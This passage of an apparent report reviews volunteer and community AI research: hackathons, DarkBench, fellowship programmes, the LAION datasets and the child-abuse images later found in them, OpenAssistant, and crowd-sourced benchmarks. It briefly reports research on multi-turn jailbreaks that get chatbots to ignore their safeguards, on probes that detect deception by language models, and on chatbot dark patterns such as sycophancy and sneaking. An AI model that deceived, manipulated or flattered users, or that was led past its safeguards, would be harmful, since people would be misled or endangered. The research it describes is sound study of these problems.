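Anthropic's circuit-tracing library was a collaboration. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it as Anthropic Fellows, with two mentors from the company. Decode Research, the group behind Neuronpedia, built the website's interface, and the graphs for Google's Gemma models relied on transcoders from Google DeepMind. Neuronpedia also thanks Anthropic for spending a lot of time helping other groups implement the method. Most of the releases that Neuronpedia features come from Anthropic, its fellows or Google DeepMind, though OpenMOSS is an exception.

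The communities also depend on companies for models. GPT-2 came from OpenAI, Gemma from Google, Llama from Meta and Qwen from Alibaba. EleutherAI's Pythia is the main alternative in this section's examples, but it is older and smaller than many of the models people now want to study.

Salaries come from a wider mix of sources. By the time of the negative results, Bloom's mentors Nanda and Conmy were at Google DeepMind, as was Callum McDougall, who had written the software for Bloom's feature pages. But *CLT-Forge* acknowledges support from German and Canadian public bodies and from philanthropic funders including Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving. Decode accepts public donations and lets anyone copy its code and data, so other people could run a version of Neuronpedia if its backers lost interest, though they could not as easily replace the steady supply of new methods from the labs.

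Outsiders can test those methods, but usually on much smaller models than the labs used. In 2026 Anthropic published natural language autoencoders, in which one model describes an activation in words and another tries to reconstruct it from the description. Neuronpedia reports that Andy Xu trained one for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. It worked surprisingly well for simple concepts, but the site's team could not get it to reproduce more complex results, such as a model planning ahead in a poem.

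A failed replication is hard to interpret in these conditions. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* describes an attempt to reproduce another 2026 Anthropic method, the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's intermediate activity into words. PyTorch had stopped releasing versions for Intel-based Macs, so the author rewrote the core of the method to run on an ordinary processor instead of moving the work to an online notebook. Two checks of the new code gave almost perfect results, so a simple programming error is unlikely to explain the failure. GPT-2 may be too small to show the effect, or the method may work less generally than it seemed to.

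## What research comes out of hackathons and short volunteer programmes?

A hackathon gives participants a topic, teammates and a deadline, whereas someone replicating a paper alone has to find their own question and the motivation to finish. In Apart Research's weekend hackathons, which it calls sprints, each team has about 48 hours to get from an idea to a short report.

*Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* is a local organiser's account of one sprint. On the Friday, 33 people, most of whom had never done AI safety research, came to a rented house. Twelve people stayed up until five in the morning to finish, and by the deadline 25 of the 33 had submitted 11 reports. The whole event covered 17 cities and drew 216 submissions, of which 13 (6%) won a prize or an honourable mention. Apart divided the six winning places among three regions, so winning depended on region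 as well as score.

*The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for an April 2026 sprint in which a panel of more than 40 judges would score projects on novelty, impact, rigour and clarity. The judges would get a short write-up of each project, with any code and data. They can spot a bad idea or a missing control from this, but they are unlikely to have time to rerun the experiments. The organisers also planned to check each submission for dangerous information before making it public.

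### From the weekend to a paper

A team that wants to continue first rewrites its report as a clearer blog post and explains how the work differs from the most similar earlier research. This post is also the team's application to the Studio, but teams can publish it and stop there, according to Apart Research's *Blogpost Studio Application*.

Apart Research's *A Global AI Safety Research Community* reports that the best 5–20% of hackathon projects are usually invited to the Studio, where a team spends two or three weeks on a post and about five on a proposal for further research. Roughly 40% of Studio participants then join the fellowship. If the same rate holds for projects, between 2% and 8% of them reach the fellowship. A fellowship lasts 12 to 24 weeks, takes at least ten hours a week and is unpaid by default. Apart provides compute, help with travel and a research manager, while the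 fellows run the experiments, write the paper as lead authors and submit it to a conference or workshop.

Apart Research published these totals in November 2025:

| Step | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People who took part in sprints | More than 5,000 | |
| Reports | 485 | About 1 for every 10 participants |
| Fellows | 105 | About 2% of participants |
| Peer-reviewed papers | 22 | About 1 for every 22 reports, or 4.5% |

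Most reports have several authors, so the number of reports understates how many participants submitted one. If the average team had three members, the 485 reports had about 1,450 authors, and around 70% of participants submitted nothing. In Bogotá only 24% submitted nothing, but people willing to spend a weekend in a rented house are probably more committed than people who sign up online.

The 4.5% figure is also rough, because some fellows work on projects that outside organisations proposed, and recent reports have had little time to become papers. Apart Research has since raised its count to more than 6,000 participants and 55 events, but it still lists 22 papers, or about one for every 270 participants.

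### DarkBench

Apart's best-known paper grew out of its sprints. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, tested chatbots for dark patterns, a term from web design for features that manipulate people into doing what they did not intend, such as a subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel. They looked for six patterns in chatbots:

- brand bias: favouring the developer's own products
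- user retention: posing as the user's friend
- sycophancy: bending the truth to agree with the user
- anthropomorphisation: implying that the chatbot is a person
- harmful generation: producing misinformation or advice for crimes
- sneaking: changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it

The team wrote some prompts for each pattern by hand, had language models generate more in the same style, and then reviewed the results and reworded some of them. This produced 660 prompts. They gave each prompt to 14 models, which produced 9,240 conversations, and had three of those models judge every conversation. Human annotators checked the judges' work.

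On average, 48% of a model's responses showed the pattern that the prompt was meant to provoke. Sneaking was the most common pattern, at 79%, and sycophancy the least common, at 13%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest overall rate, 30%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B shared the highest, 61%.

The prompts were designed to elicit dark patterns, so the 48% figure is weak evidence of how often ordinary users meet them. The judging was also not entirely neutral, since Gemini rated brand bias in Gemini models more leniently than the other two judges did. Kran and colleagues claim that some models are "explicitly designed to favor their developers' products", but their test can't establish this because it only measures what a model writes. A model might praise its developer's products because its training text did. Similarly, a model may change a text's meaning, which counts as sneaking, only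 because it summarised the text badly.

The idea suited a weekend event because several people can invent categories and write trap prompts at once, and see within minutes whether a prompt works. The rest took longer, as the team experimented with nine patterns before settling on six, and had to collect and check 27,720 verdicts from the judges. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, chose the paper for an oral presentation in 2025, which Apart describes as the top 1.8%. The paper then became the starting point for another weekend event, the *Dark Patterns AI Hackathon* in Zürich.

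DarkBench is Apart's best case and not a typical one. Its first author, Esben Kran, was Apart's chief executive, and another author, Sami Jawhar, listed an affiliation with METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, paid for the work, and Apart sponsored the compute. A newcomer's weekend project has none of this support unless the newcomer gets through the later stages.

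### EleutherAI's summer programme

EleutherAI's Summer of Open AI Research accepted at most 28% of applicants in 2025. Of the 142 people accepted, 99 (70%) were still active at the end. The organisers thought this retention rate was surprisingly good and expected a lower one the next year.

The programme's four listed papers appeared at workshops, which are small meetings attached to larger conferences. Workshops usually have their own, lighter review, and many accept preliminary results. The papers have 27 authors, including some mentors, so fewer than one in five of the people EleutherAI accepted became an author. Most of the participants who did were publishing for the first time, and many had kept working for months after the programme ended. Other projects produced a Python package or a website.

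Only one of the four papers is about safety. It proposes a guardrail against hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. The others are about continuing a piece of piano music, compressing audio for language models, and the difficulty that image-and-text models have with spatial relations. EleutherAI had invited projects from across AI research, so these three were within its scope.

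In 2026 EleutherAI ran the programme for five weeks and listed 16 projects, three of them under safety. It has reported three workshop papers so far, two of them about astronomy. The third is about inoculation prompting, in which developers ask a model for a bad trait, such as flattery, during training so that the model is less likely to show it afterwards. Testing many such prompts by training a model on each takes a lot of compute, so the project looked for a way to find good ones with less. Over two years, the programme has produced seven papers, two of them on safety, although several of the unfinished interpretability projects could add to this.

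The inoculation project built on exploratory work done earlier that year in another programme, SPAR. If SPAR also counts the paper, anyone who adds up the programmes' totals will count it twice.

### Programmes that last for months

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs newcomers with experienced mentors for three months of part-time, remote work. It presented more than 40 projects at its online demo day in May 2025 (SPAR, 2025) and more than 90 that December, and it offered more than 130 for spring 2026.

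SPAR tells applicants in *Research program for AI risks* that "most projects in SPAR result in papers", and mentions papers accepted at ICML and at NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference. If "most" means more than half, the December group alone should produce over 45 papers. That would be far more than Apart's total, but the figures are not comparable because SPAR's "papers" could include unreviewed preprints. A list of every project's outcome, including projects that stopped, would show how many led to papers and whether those papers were reviewed.

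AI Safety Camp, which has run since 2018, comes closer to publishing such a list. Its teams also work for about three months, on projects that the camp selected in advance. It describes the outcomes of the projects in its tenth edition, which ran from January to April 2025, and some of them produced solid research. One team automated attacks that get a chatbot to ignore its safeguards over several messages, and found that these worked better than single-message attacks, even on the best models. Another looked for signs that the small model Gemma-2-2B chooses a later word in advance and writes towards it. The model often improvised instead, even on tasks where earlier researchers had found planning in other models.

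A third team, made up of a few volunteers, trained linear probes, the simple detectors that Smith and colleagues used for harmful requests, to detect deception by language models. After about six weeks it submitted a workshop paper reporting that probes do roughly as well as a second language model asked to judge the text. Researchers at Apollo Research, a funded professional safety organisation, reached a similar conclusion at about the same time. This is a rare chance to compare volunteers' results with those of a funded group, though it does not show that the volunteers tested their conclusion as thoroughly.

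Other projects produced less. A team of 23 tried to interpret models that predict sequences of numbers, which seemed likely to be easier to understand than language models, but had only preliminary results by the end. Some teams did public outreach instead of research. One made short videos about reckless AI companies and handed out flyers in San Francisco several days a week.

The camp's organisers also paid for an outside assessment by Arb Research, a consultancy whose directors had attended the camp. The assessment, by Holton and Yagudin, repeats the organisers' list of important publications by alumni, including *Goal Misgeneralization*, which is about systems that keep their skills in a new situation but use them to pursue the wrong goal. Follow-on projects had raised about $600,000 in grants. Holton and Yagudin did not grade the research because they thought its quality was too hard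 to assess, and they judged the camp's main contribution to be new researchers.

### Do sprints produce research?

A sprint by itself mostly produces pilot studies. A team of three working 15 hours a day puts in 90 hours over a weekend. A peer-reviewed paper takes roughly 600 more hours, based on Apart's record of almost five fellows per paper and its minimum commitment of 120 hours per fellow (ten hours a week for 12 weeks).

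It also takes money. Apart Research says that a sprint costs about $12,500, a place in the Studio $1,000 and a fellowship $5,000. At those prices, the programme up to November 2025 would have cost:

- 45 sprints: $562,500
- 45 Studio places: $45,000
- 105 fellowships: $525,000

The estimated total cost is about $1.13 million, or $51,000 for each of the 22 papers. Earlier events may have cost less, and the estimate leaves out the fellows' unpaid time and the donated compute. Holton and Yagudin estimate that supporting an AI safety researcher through a charitable grant costs roughly $80,000 a year, so $51,000 would pay for nearly eight months. Many full-time researchers finish a paper in that time, so a funder whose only goal was papers would have no strong reason to prefer hackathons.

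Paper counts are biased too, because they favour projects that can be finished quickly. A team with a few months and a conference deadline will tend to choose a small experiment on an existing model over a question that might take a year and come to nothing. Workshops make small experiments easier to publish. Between June and November 2025, Apart's teams had one paper accepted for the main NeurIPS conference and at least four for its workshops. Some of these papers might have been written without the programme. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) looked at 17 programmes, including Apart, SPAR and AI Safety Camp, and found none that had published a comparison of its participants with the applicants it rejected. Such a comparison could cover publications as well as later jobs.

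The organisers reply that producing papers is only one of their aims. Apart Research calls it "a feature" that most people leave after a sprint or the Studio, because they have gained some research experience and staff can concentrate on the most promising teams. It answers the complaint that it just runs hackathons by saying that most of its working hours go into the later, mentored stages. This is a fair answer and fits the arithmetic above, but it also means that the research depends more on those stages than on the weekend hackathons that bring Apart most of its publicity.

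Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues add that a sprint is a way of searching for ideas. Many teams attack a problem independently, and the organisers learn which parts seem tractable and which parts specialists have overlooked. This makes sense even if most projects fail. Suppose each report has a 4.5% chance of leading to a paper, independently of the others. A sprint with 20 reports then has about a 60% chance of leading to at least one paper (1 − 0.955²⁰), and a sprint with 70 reports has about a 96% chance. The organisers only need to recognise a promising report when they read it, not predict which team will succeed. The failures are useful to other researchers too, but only if somebody writes down what the teams tried and why it didn't work. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues proposed a conference talk on the findings from all four topics of their biosecurity sprint, which would share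 some of this information.

Sprints can also produce useful work other than papers. METR needed hundreds of tasks for testing AI models, and Apart organised outside contributors to create them. Each task was separate, so METR could use a good one even if its author never contributed again.

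## What do the LAION image datasets show about quality control by volunteers?

The volunteers of LAION, the nonprofit that publishes lists of image links and captions, could look at only a tiny fraction of what they released, whereas METR could try out each task that Apart's contributors sent in. LAION's largest dataset, LAION-5B, has 5.85 billion entries, and a person viewing one picture a second during normal working hours would need about 800 years to see them all. Programs therefore did nearly all the checking, and in December 2023 a researcher showed that they had let through links to images of child sexual abuse.

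### How LAION built the datasets

In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a caption, but kept private the 400 million image-caption pairs it was trained on. LAION's volunteers wanted a public equivalent of that dataset. *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu et al., 2021) presents one of about the same size, and *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont et al., 2022) describes one 14 times as large, made with nearly the same method.

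LAION found its images through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Many web pages include alternative text for each image, which screen readers read aloud to blind users, and LAION used this text as captions. Its program skipped images with captions of fewer than five characters or very small file sizes, and downloaded the rest on about 300 cheap rented machines. Each machine could process 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes, so together they would need about 145 days for 50 billion links, which fits the collection period of September 2021 to January 2022. Members of the Discord server also lent their own computers. Hugging Face and Stability AI sponsored the project, but the people who built the dataset were unpaid.

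LAION then used CLIP to choose which pairs to keep. CLIP converts an image and its caption into two lists of numbers with the same number of entries. The pair's score is the cosine similarity of the lists, which is calculated by multiplying the numbers in matching positions, adding the results, and dividing by the product of the lists' magnitudes. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), that gives (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. Unrelated lists score close to 0. LAION kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28 and other pairs that scored at least 0.26, which removed almost 90% of the 50 billion pairs. It published the links, captions and scores but not the images. The German photographer Robert Kneschke later sued LAION over the downloading of images.

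This filter tests only whether a caption fits its picture, so a harmful picture with an accurate caption passes. LAION used separate programs to look for harmful content. It removed images that the programs flagged as illegal, but only tagged pornography and other offensive material, so that safety researchers could study it and other users could leave it out. The programs tagged about 3% of the images as explicit. In LAION's own test on 3,000 hand-labelled images, the tagging program was right 96.1% of the time. The same error rate across the whole dataset would mean about 228 million wrong tags, though the test images may have been harder or easier than average.

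The dataset worked well for its main purpose. On ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, the largest CLIP model that OpenAI had released scored 75.6%. A model of the same design scored 72.8% after training on LAION-400M and 75.2% after training on the English part of LAION-5B. Stability AI and others used parts of LAION-5B to train Stable Diffusion. *LAION-5B* warned against using the data for anything other than research, but the dataset's licence allowed any use. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) still describes the LAION family as the most common choice for reproducing CLIP.

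### Warnings from 2021 to 2023

The first outside audit appeared within weeks of LAION-400M's release. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, typed ordinary words into LAION's public search page and got pornography, including scenes of rape, for many harmless words connected with women. They also doubted LAION's statement that less than 1% of the images were explicit. Of 16,766 captions that contained "nun", 2,761 had a sexual term in the caption or the link, and LAION's program had tagged only 273 of those as explicit. This check was crude because its list of terms included "hot", which a simple text search also finds in "photo", so the true number was probably lower than 2,761. The search page results are stronger evidence because they didn't depend on that list.

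They also showed that CLIP can give a worse caption a higher score. They compared two captions for a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins. "This is a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag" scored 0.28, below LAION-400M's cut-off of 0.3. A caption that called her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31 and would have passed.

Birhane and colleagues praised LAION for letting outsiders see this kind of data at all, but argued that it had published cheaply collected data and left the expensive work of cleaning it to others. LAION's fundraising page had promised at least a billion more image-text pairs for every $5,000, and cleaning them would cost far more. The auditors reported nausea and headaches from looking at a small selection, and suggested licensing the data for research only. LAION cited the audit as a reason for the better tags in LAION-5B, but did not delay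 that larger release.

By 2023 other researchers had found that about 700 million pairs, nearly 30% of the English part of LAION-5B, were duplicates. Training on duplicates wastes compute and makes a model more likely to memorise the repeated images.

Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, ran a program that detects hateful text on 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the English part of LAION-5B. It flagged 0.298% of the first group and 0.344% of the second. That is an increase of 15%, though they report a more cautious 12%, which compares the top of the first estimate's margin of error with the bottom of the second's. LAION had lowered its CLIP cut-off from 0.3 to 0.28 between the two datasets, which may explain some of the increase. The total number of hateful captions is less certain than the increase, because a program that flags about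 one caption in 300 could be wrong about many of those it flags. For example, it scored a headline about taxes and illegal immigrants 0.90 out of 1 for hate. LAION's tags for explicit images missed many of the hateful captions because the tagging program checked only the images.

An earlier version of the study, *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, also compared models trained on the two datasets. The model trained on the larger dataset was twice as likely as the other to match photographs of Black women with the word "criminal", and five times as likely to do so with photographs of Black men.

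### The Stanford report

LAION's organisers knew that illegal images might be among the links. In 2021 a researcher asked about this on the group's Discord server, and lead engineer Richard Vencu replied that LAION had tried to remove such things but "there's no guarantee all of them are out". 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) quotes this exchange. It also describes how a user reported an entry in August 2022 because its caption suggested abuse. One of LAION-5B's engineers replied seven months later that the link was dead and that they had removed it anyway.

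David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, began investigating in September 2023 after a tip from someone who had been unable to get anyone to act. He published the results that December in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023). Thiel found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and outside bodies confirmed 1,008 of them.

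The investigation relied mainly on hashes, short codes that a program computes from an image. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes for known abuse images, so a computer can recognise these images without anyone looking at them. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers viewed none of the abuse images. They reported matches to the authorised organisations in the United States and Canada, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where it could.

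About 30% of the links that Thiel checked no longer worked. Some of the images they pointed to may have been online when developers downloaded the dataset to train models. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times what the study had found.

### The repair

LAION withdrew LAION-5B and LAION-400M on 19 December 2023, and published Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. The Internet Watch Foundation in Britain supplied 2.2 million hashes and the Canadian centre supplied 14 million (LAION, 2024). Thiel sent another 3,114.

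LAION could compare these lists with its own data without opening any links, because it had already computed a hash for every image in early 2023. It had made the hashes to detect whether someone had replaced the picture behind an old link to corrupt models trained on the dataset.

The matches were:

- Canadian Centre for Child Protection: 1,129
- Internet Watch Foundation: 18
- Thiel: 1,714

The lists produced 2,861 matches in total, but they overlap, so LAION removed 2,236 distinct links. These include all 1,008 that outside bodies had confirmed for Thiel.

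LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the links to potential abuse images known to its partners, and argues that about 1,228 of them were probably dead. LAION is wrong to say that this number refutes claims of many thousands, because the count doesn't measure unknown material. An exact hash identifies only identical copies of an image, and no list includes images that nobody has reported. Dead links also matter for models trained in 2022, when more of them worked.

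Re-LAION-5B has about 5.5 billion pairs and comes in two versions. LAION also removed other entries that its filters flagged as risky, about 65 million from one version and 176 million from the stricter one. This probably removed some unknown abuse material as well, and it prevents people from picking out the 2,236 links by comparing the new dataset with the old one. LAION also removed links that Human Rights Watch had reported as exposing children's private information, although it could confirm the problem for only some of them. Researchers who want the new dataset now have to state their affiliation and agree to conditions.

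The repair came too late for models already trained. Thiel told Hendrix that there were probably thousands of models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and that these models, rather than the dataset, caused most of the harm. Cleaner data would not fully solve the problem for future models either. CISPA's *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* reports a 2026 study in which removing images of children from the training data gave only limited protection.

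### Why did the filters fail?

Even a very good filter is inadequate at this scale. If a filter lets through one bad item for every million entries it keeps, a dataset of 5.85 billion entries still contains 5,850 bad ones. LAION's rate for known child abuse images was lower, at about one in 2.6 million. That rate would be excellent for blurred photographs or mismatched captions, but it is unacceptable for images of child abuse because each one records a crime against a real child.

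Spot checks are unlikely to find faults this rare. They occur once in 2.6 million entries, so a random sample of a million has only about a 32% chance of containing one. LAION could measure the quality of its captions quite well by inspecting a few thousand images, but would almost certainly find none of these faults.

A shortage of people plausibly explains why LAION missed hateful captions, since somebody has to read them and judge them in context. It doesn't explain well why LAION missed known abuse images, which computers can find by comparing hashes. LAION already had the computers to download billions of images. Volunteers should not look for abuse images at all, since viewing them is a crime in many countries and can be traumatic.

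Legal access to lists of abuse-image hashes is a better explanation. The organisations that keep these lists control who gets them, so a volunteer cannot just download one. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, the checking service that Thiel used, allowed about five requests a second by default. At that rate, checking 5.85 billion links would take 37 years. LAION would have needed the lists themselves, and a new group of volunteers might well have found them hard to get in 2021. But the Internet Watch Foundation sent its first list about two months after the withdrawal, and the Canadian centre sent one a month later. Thiel thinks LAION could have removed all the known material while it was collecting the data if it had consulted such an organisation at the start. LAION instead wrote its own filter, which relied partly on concepts that CLIP could not recognise in a picture.

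LAION's decision to release the data before an independent audit probably mattered most. In 2021, Vencu knew about the risk, and Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe warned that web-scale datasets capture illegal images. LAION could have given the larger dataset to a few auditors first, or restricted access as it did in 2024. Instead, *LAION-5B* presented the public release as the community's first chance to audit and improve data on this scale. Thiel told Fortune (2023) that, as in much of the technology sector, things had been "overlooked in a rush to get things out there".

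This was the "many eyes" claim about open-source software applied to data, and it had the same problem as with Heartbleed. In the almost 21 months between LAION-5B's planned release date and Thiel's report, many people used the dataset, but very few could lawfully and safely check it for abuse images. Shortly before the report, an ethics researcher at Hugging Face wrote that people had spent a lot of time looking for such images in the data and had found none. This was weak evidence that there were none, because the people looking did not have the right tools.

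Outside review did not catch the problem either. The University of Washington told the team that the work needed no ethics review because the data was public and the researchers did not interact with the people in it. The ethics reviewers at NeurIPS, where the paper appeared, found no serious issues. A funded team would normally rely on the same kinds of review.

### LAION's defence, and datasets that nobody can check

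LAION's main reply is that openness made the audit possible. Thiel agrees, and told Hendrix that the study could happen only because LAION had been transparent about its data. Openness also let LAION's partners help repair the data and lets other people check the result. It does not excuse publishing the data before auditors had seen it, since LAION could have given them access without releasing it to everyone.

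LAION also complains that Stanford told it too late. It learned of the findings from Bloomberg one day before publication, although Stanford had known of at least some of the links for weeks or months. Computer security researchers usually warn the people responsible privately and give them time to fix a fault. LAION has a fair point, because with an earlier warning it could have taken the data offline sooner. But the investigation started only in September, so earlier notice would have saved three months at most, and LAION had taken seven months to deal with the user's report in 2022.

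The case does not show that volunteers check data less carefully than companies do, because outsiders do not know how well any company cleaned its training data. OpenAI has never released CLIP's training data, and Google did not release the 6.6 billion pairs used to train its BASIC model, a larger set than LAION-5B. A large company can afford lawyers and a child-safety team, and may already have access to hash lists. It can also block harmful requests after training, which LAION cannot do for people who download its data. Still, Thiel suspects that other image generators have the same problem to varying degrees.

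Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) called the case an extreme example of developers not having or not sharing clear records of their training data. That describes closed developers better than LAION, which published a list of every link. Google audited LAION-400M after using it for the first version of its image generator Imagen, which it never released. According to Thiel's report, its developers found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, and considered the dataset unfit for public use. If only open datasets cause scandals, other groups may conclude that hiding their data is safer than cleaning it.

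*Who's in and who's out?* (2024) notes that the makers of DataComp, a later open dataset, discarded images and captions that their programs classified as explicit, whereas LAION originally tagged such content and let users decide whether to exclude it.

### OpenAssistant: data that volunteers wrote themselves

LAION's members also helped run OpenAssistant, a project with much closer human checking that collected conversations for training a chatbot to be helpful and safe. Companies usually pay people to write and rank such examples and often keep the results private. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that more than 13,500 volunteers produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages and gave 461,292 quality ratings. Machines generated about 5% of the messages, and people wrote the rest.

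The website split the work into small tasks, much as Zooniverse does. One volunteer wrote an opening request, and several others checked it for spam and rated it. If it passed, more volunteers wrote replies as the assistant. Others labelled and ranked those replies, and the conversation could then branch in several directions. The site automatically removed messages that several people marked as spam. Moderators reviewed messages that volunteers had labelled as hateful, sexual or otherwise inappropriate.

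Contributors earned points for each task, and extra points if other people ranked their replies highly. Moderators had a "Trollboard" that ranked users by complaints and negative votes, so a few moderators could focus on the users most likely to cause trouble instead of reading everything.

Kilcher and colleagues tested the moderation by running 74,781 messages through a program that detects offensive language. Volunteers and moderators had deleted 3,422 of them, or 4.6%. The deleted messages scored higher on every measure, averaging 1.39% for sexually explicit language, for example, against 0.18% for those that stayed. Moderation therefore removed messages that were worse on average, but this does not show how many bad ones remained. The program also could not detect whether a polite answer was true.

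Many volunteers preferred the easy job of writing opening requests. They wrote so many that the site had to choose among them by lottery. Of the 66,497 conversations, 52,159 never got beyond the first message and only 10,968 were complete.

The benefits for models were mixed. Kilcher and colleagues say that models trained on the conversations consistently beat the originals on standard tests. Falcon-40B, an open-weight model, improved from 72.3 to 74.0 points, but EleutherAI's Pythia-12B fell slightly, from 60.33 to 60.28. These tests mostly measure knowledge and reasoning, so they may not capture improvements in how helpful or polite a model is.

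OpenAssistant's checks would not have worked for LAION-5B, which has about 36,000 times as many entries as OpenAssistant has messages. OpenAssistant's volunteers gave almost three ratings per message. At the same pace, rating LAION-5B as thoroughly would take about 490 million volunteers.

Human checking also brought in the volunteers' tastes. Of the 270 contributors who answered a survey, 89.1% identified as male, and their median age was 26. A small number of people did much of the work. More ratings from the same volunteers could catch spam and careless answers, but could not show what other people would have found unhelpful or offensive.

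## How reliable are benchmarks built from open calls for questions?

Exam questions are harder to check than chatbot replies, which OpenAssistant's volunteers could judge by reading them. One question in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. A reviewer who doesn't study bird anatomy has to trust the question's author or spend an afternoon reading the literature. Open calls attract many questions like this because they are meant to collect knowledge the core team lacks, and the team then has to decide which answers to believe.

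### BIG-bench: review in public

Google researchers organised BIG-bench, an early and very large benchmark of this kind. Its 2022 paper, *Beyond the Imitation Game* by Srivastava, Rastogi and colleagues, presents 204 tasks and has 450 authors. The tasks include guessing a film from a row of emoji, finding a checkmate in one move, and solving riddles in Kannada, a language of southern India.

Contributors submitted each task as a pull request, as Khan did with a bias test for EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness, and reviewers discussed the tasks publicly on GitHub. The organisers wanted tasks that models of the time could not fully solve, but they did not reject individual questions because a model got them right. They also had people attempt the tasks, to compare their scores with the models'.

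The main weakness of this design is that the questions and answers are on the web, where developers collect training text. The organisers put a canary string, a unique line of characters, into the task files so that developers could find and exclude them. This works only if every developer filters out the files without mistakes. In 2023 OpenAI reported that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, and it left the benchmark out of its results.

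### The Inverse Scaling Prize: an open call for failures

Larger language models usually do better than smaller ones. In June 2022, a group of researchers including Ian McKenzie and Ethan Perez offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger models do worse. Such tasks matter for safety because developers who expect every fault to shrink as models grow have little reason to fix those faults now.

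In hindsight neglect, one of the winning tasks, the model judges whether taking a bet was the right decision. Suppose someone takes a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $5, and happens to win. On average, such a bet loses $89.50 (0.9 × −100 + 0.1 × 5), so taking it was a mistake. The prompt first gives several solved examples in which every good bet won and every bad one lost. Larger models were more likely to pick up this misleading pattern and judge the decision by its outcome.

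The organisers tested each submission's central claim by running the task on models of several sizes, including private ones that contestants could not use, and checking whether scores fell as model size increased. They awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000 each and no first or second prizes.

Some of the trends did not last. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tested the 11 winning tasks on models trained with up to five times as much compute. As models grew, scores still fell steadily on only four tasks, fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one. GPT-4 later got every hindsight neglect question right.

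The problem here was extrapolation, not the answer keys. The contest correctly found that certain distractions mislead medium-sized models, but a trend across the models of 2022 was weak evidence about larger ones. A safety researcher who cited hindsight neglect as a danger that grows with scale would have been wrong within a year.

### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

HLE accepted only questions that models failed to answer. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI offered 50 prizes of $5,000 and 500 prizes of $500, a total of $500,000, along with co-authorship for anyone whose question they accepted. Each contributor had to supply an answer, a detailed explanation, and their name and institution. Each question had to have one short, definite answer that a quick web search would not find.

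Before a question reached a human reviewer, several leading models tried to answer it. If they got it right, the organisers' system rejected it. Multiple-choice questions went through only if the models did worse on average than random guessing. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the HLE paper in the journal *Nature*, gives approximate numbers for each stage:

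- attempts that the system logged: over 70,000
- questions that the models failed: 13,000
- candidates left after expert review and revision: 6,000
- questions published: 2,500, with a further set kept private

Reviewers for *Humanity's Last Exam* had graduate degrees and chose questions in their own fields. Each question got one to three reviews in the first round, mainly to help its author improve it. In the second round, organisers and trained reviewers picked the final set. But Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that reviewers did not have to verify the whole explanation if that would take more than five minutes. Verifying the explanation for a graduate-level problem often takes longer than that.

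The first scores were very low, with GPT-4o at 2.7% and OpenAI's o1 at 8.0%. According to the *Nature* version, this was partly by design, since the organisers had removed questions that existing models could answer. The early scores are therefore poor evidence of how far models were from human experts, although they left plenty of room to measure later progress. GPT-5, which came out after the questions were public, got 25.3%.

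### How the filter collects wrong answers

A model can fail a question because the question is hard or because the answer key is wrong. The filter treats both cases alike. Suppose 1,000 people each submit a question, 5% of the keys are wrong, and the models can solve 80% of the sound questions:

- wrong keys: 50, and the models "fail" all of them
- sound questions: 950, of which the models solve 760 and fail 190
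- questions that pass the filter: 50 + 190 = 240
- share with a wrong key: 50 ÷ 240, or about 21%

Although the question writers were right 95% of the time, about a fifth of the surviving questions have wrong answer keys. The problem gets worse as models improve. If models could solve 95% of the sound questions, only 47 or 48 of those would survive, and just over half of the set would have wrong keys. Review can reduce this share. If reviewers caught 60% of the 50 wrong keys in the first example, 20 would remain among 210 questions, slightly under 10%.

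The calculation assumes that models never match a wrong answer key. They sometimes do, because they share the author's misconception, and the filter then happens to remove a bad question. The incentives, however, tend to let more bad questions through. Authors can reword a question that is too easy and try again. They get the same message, that the models failed, whether their question is excellent or its key is wrong, and they may win $500 in either case.

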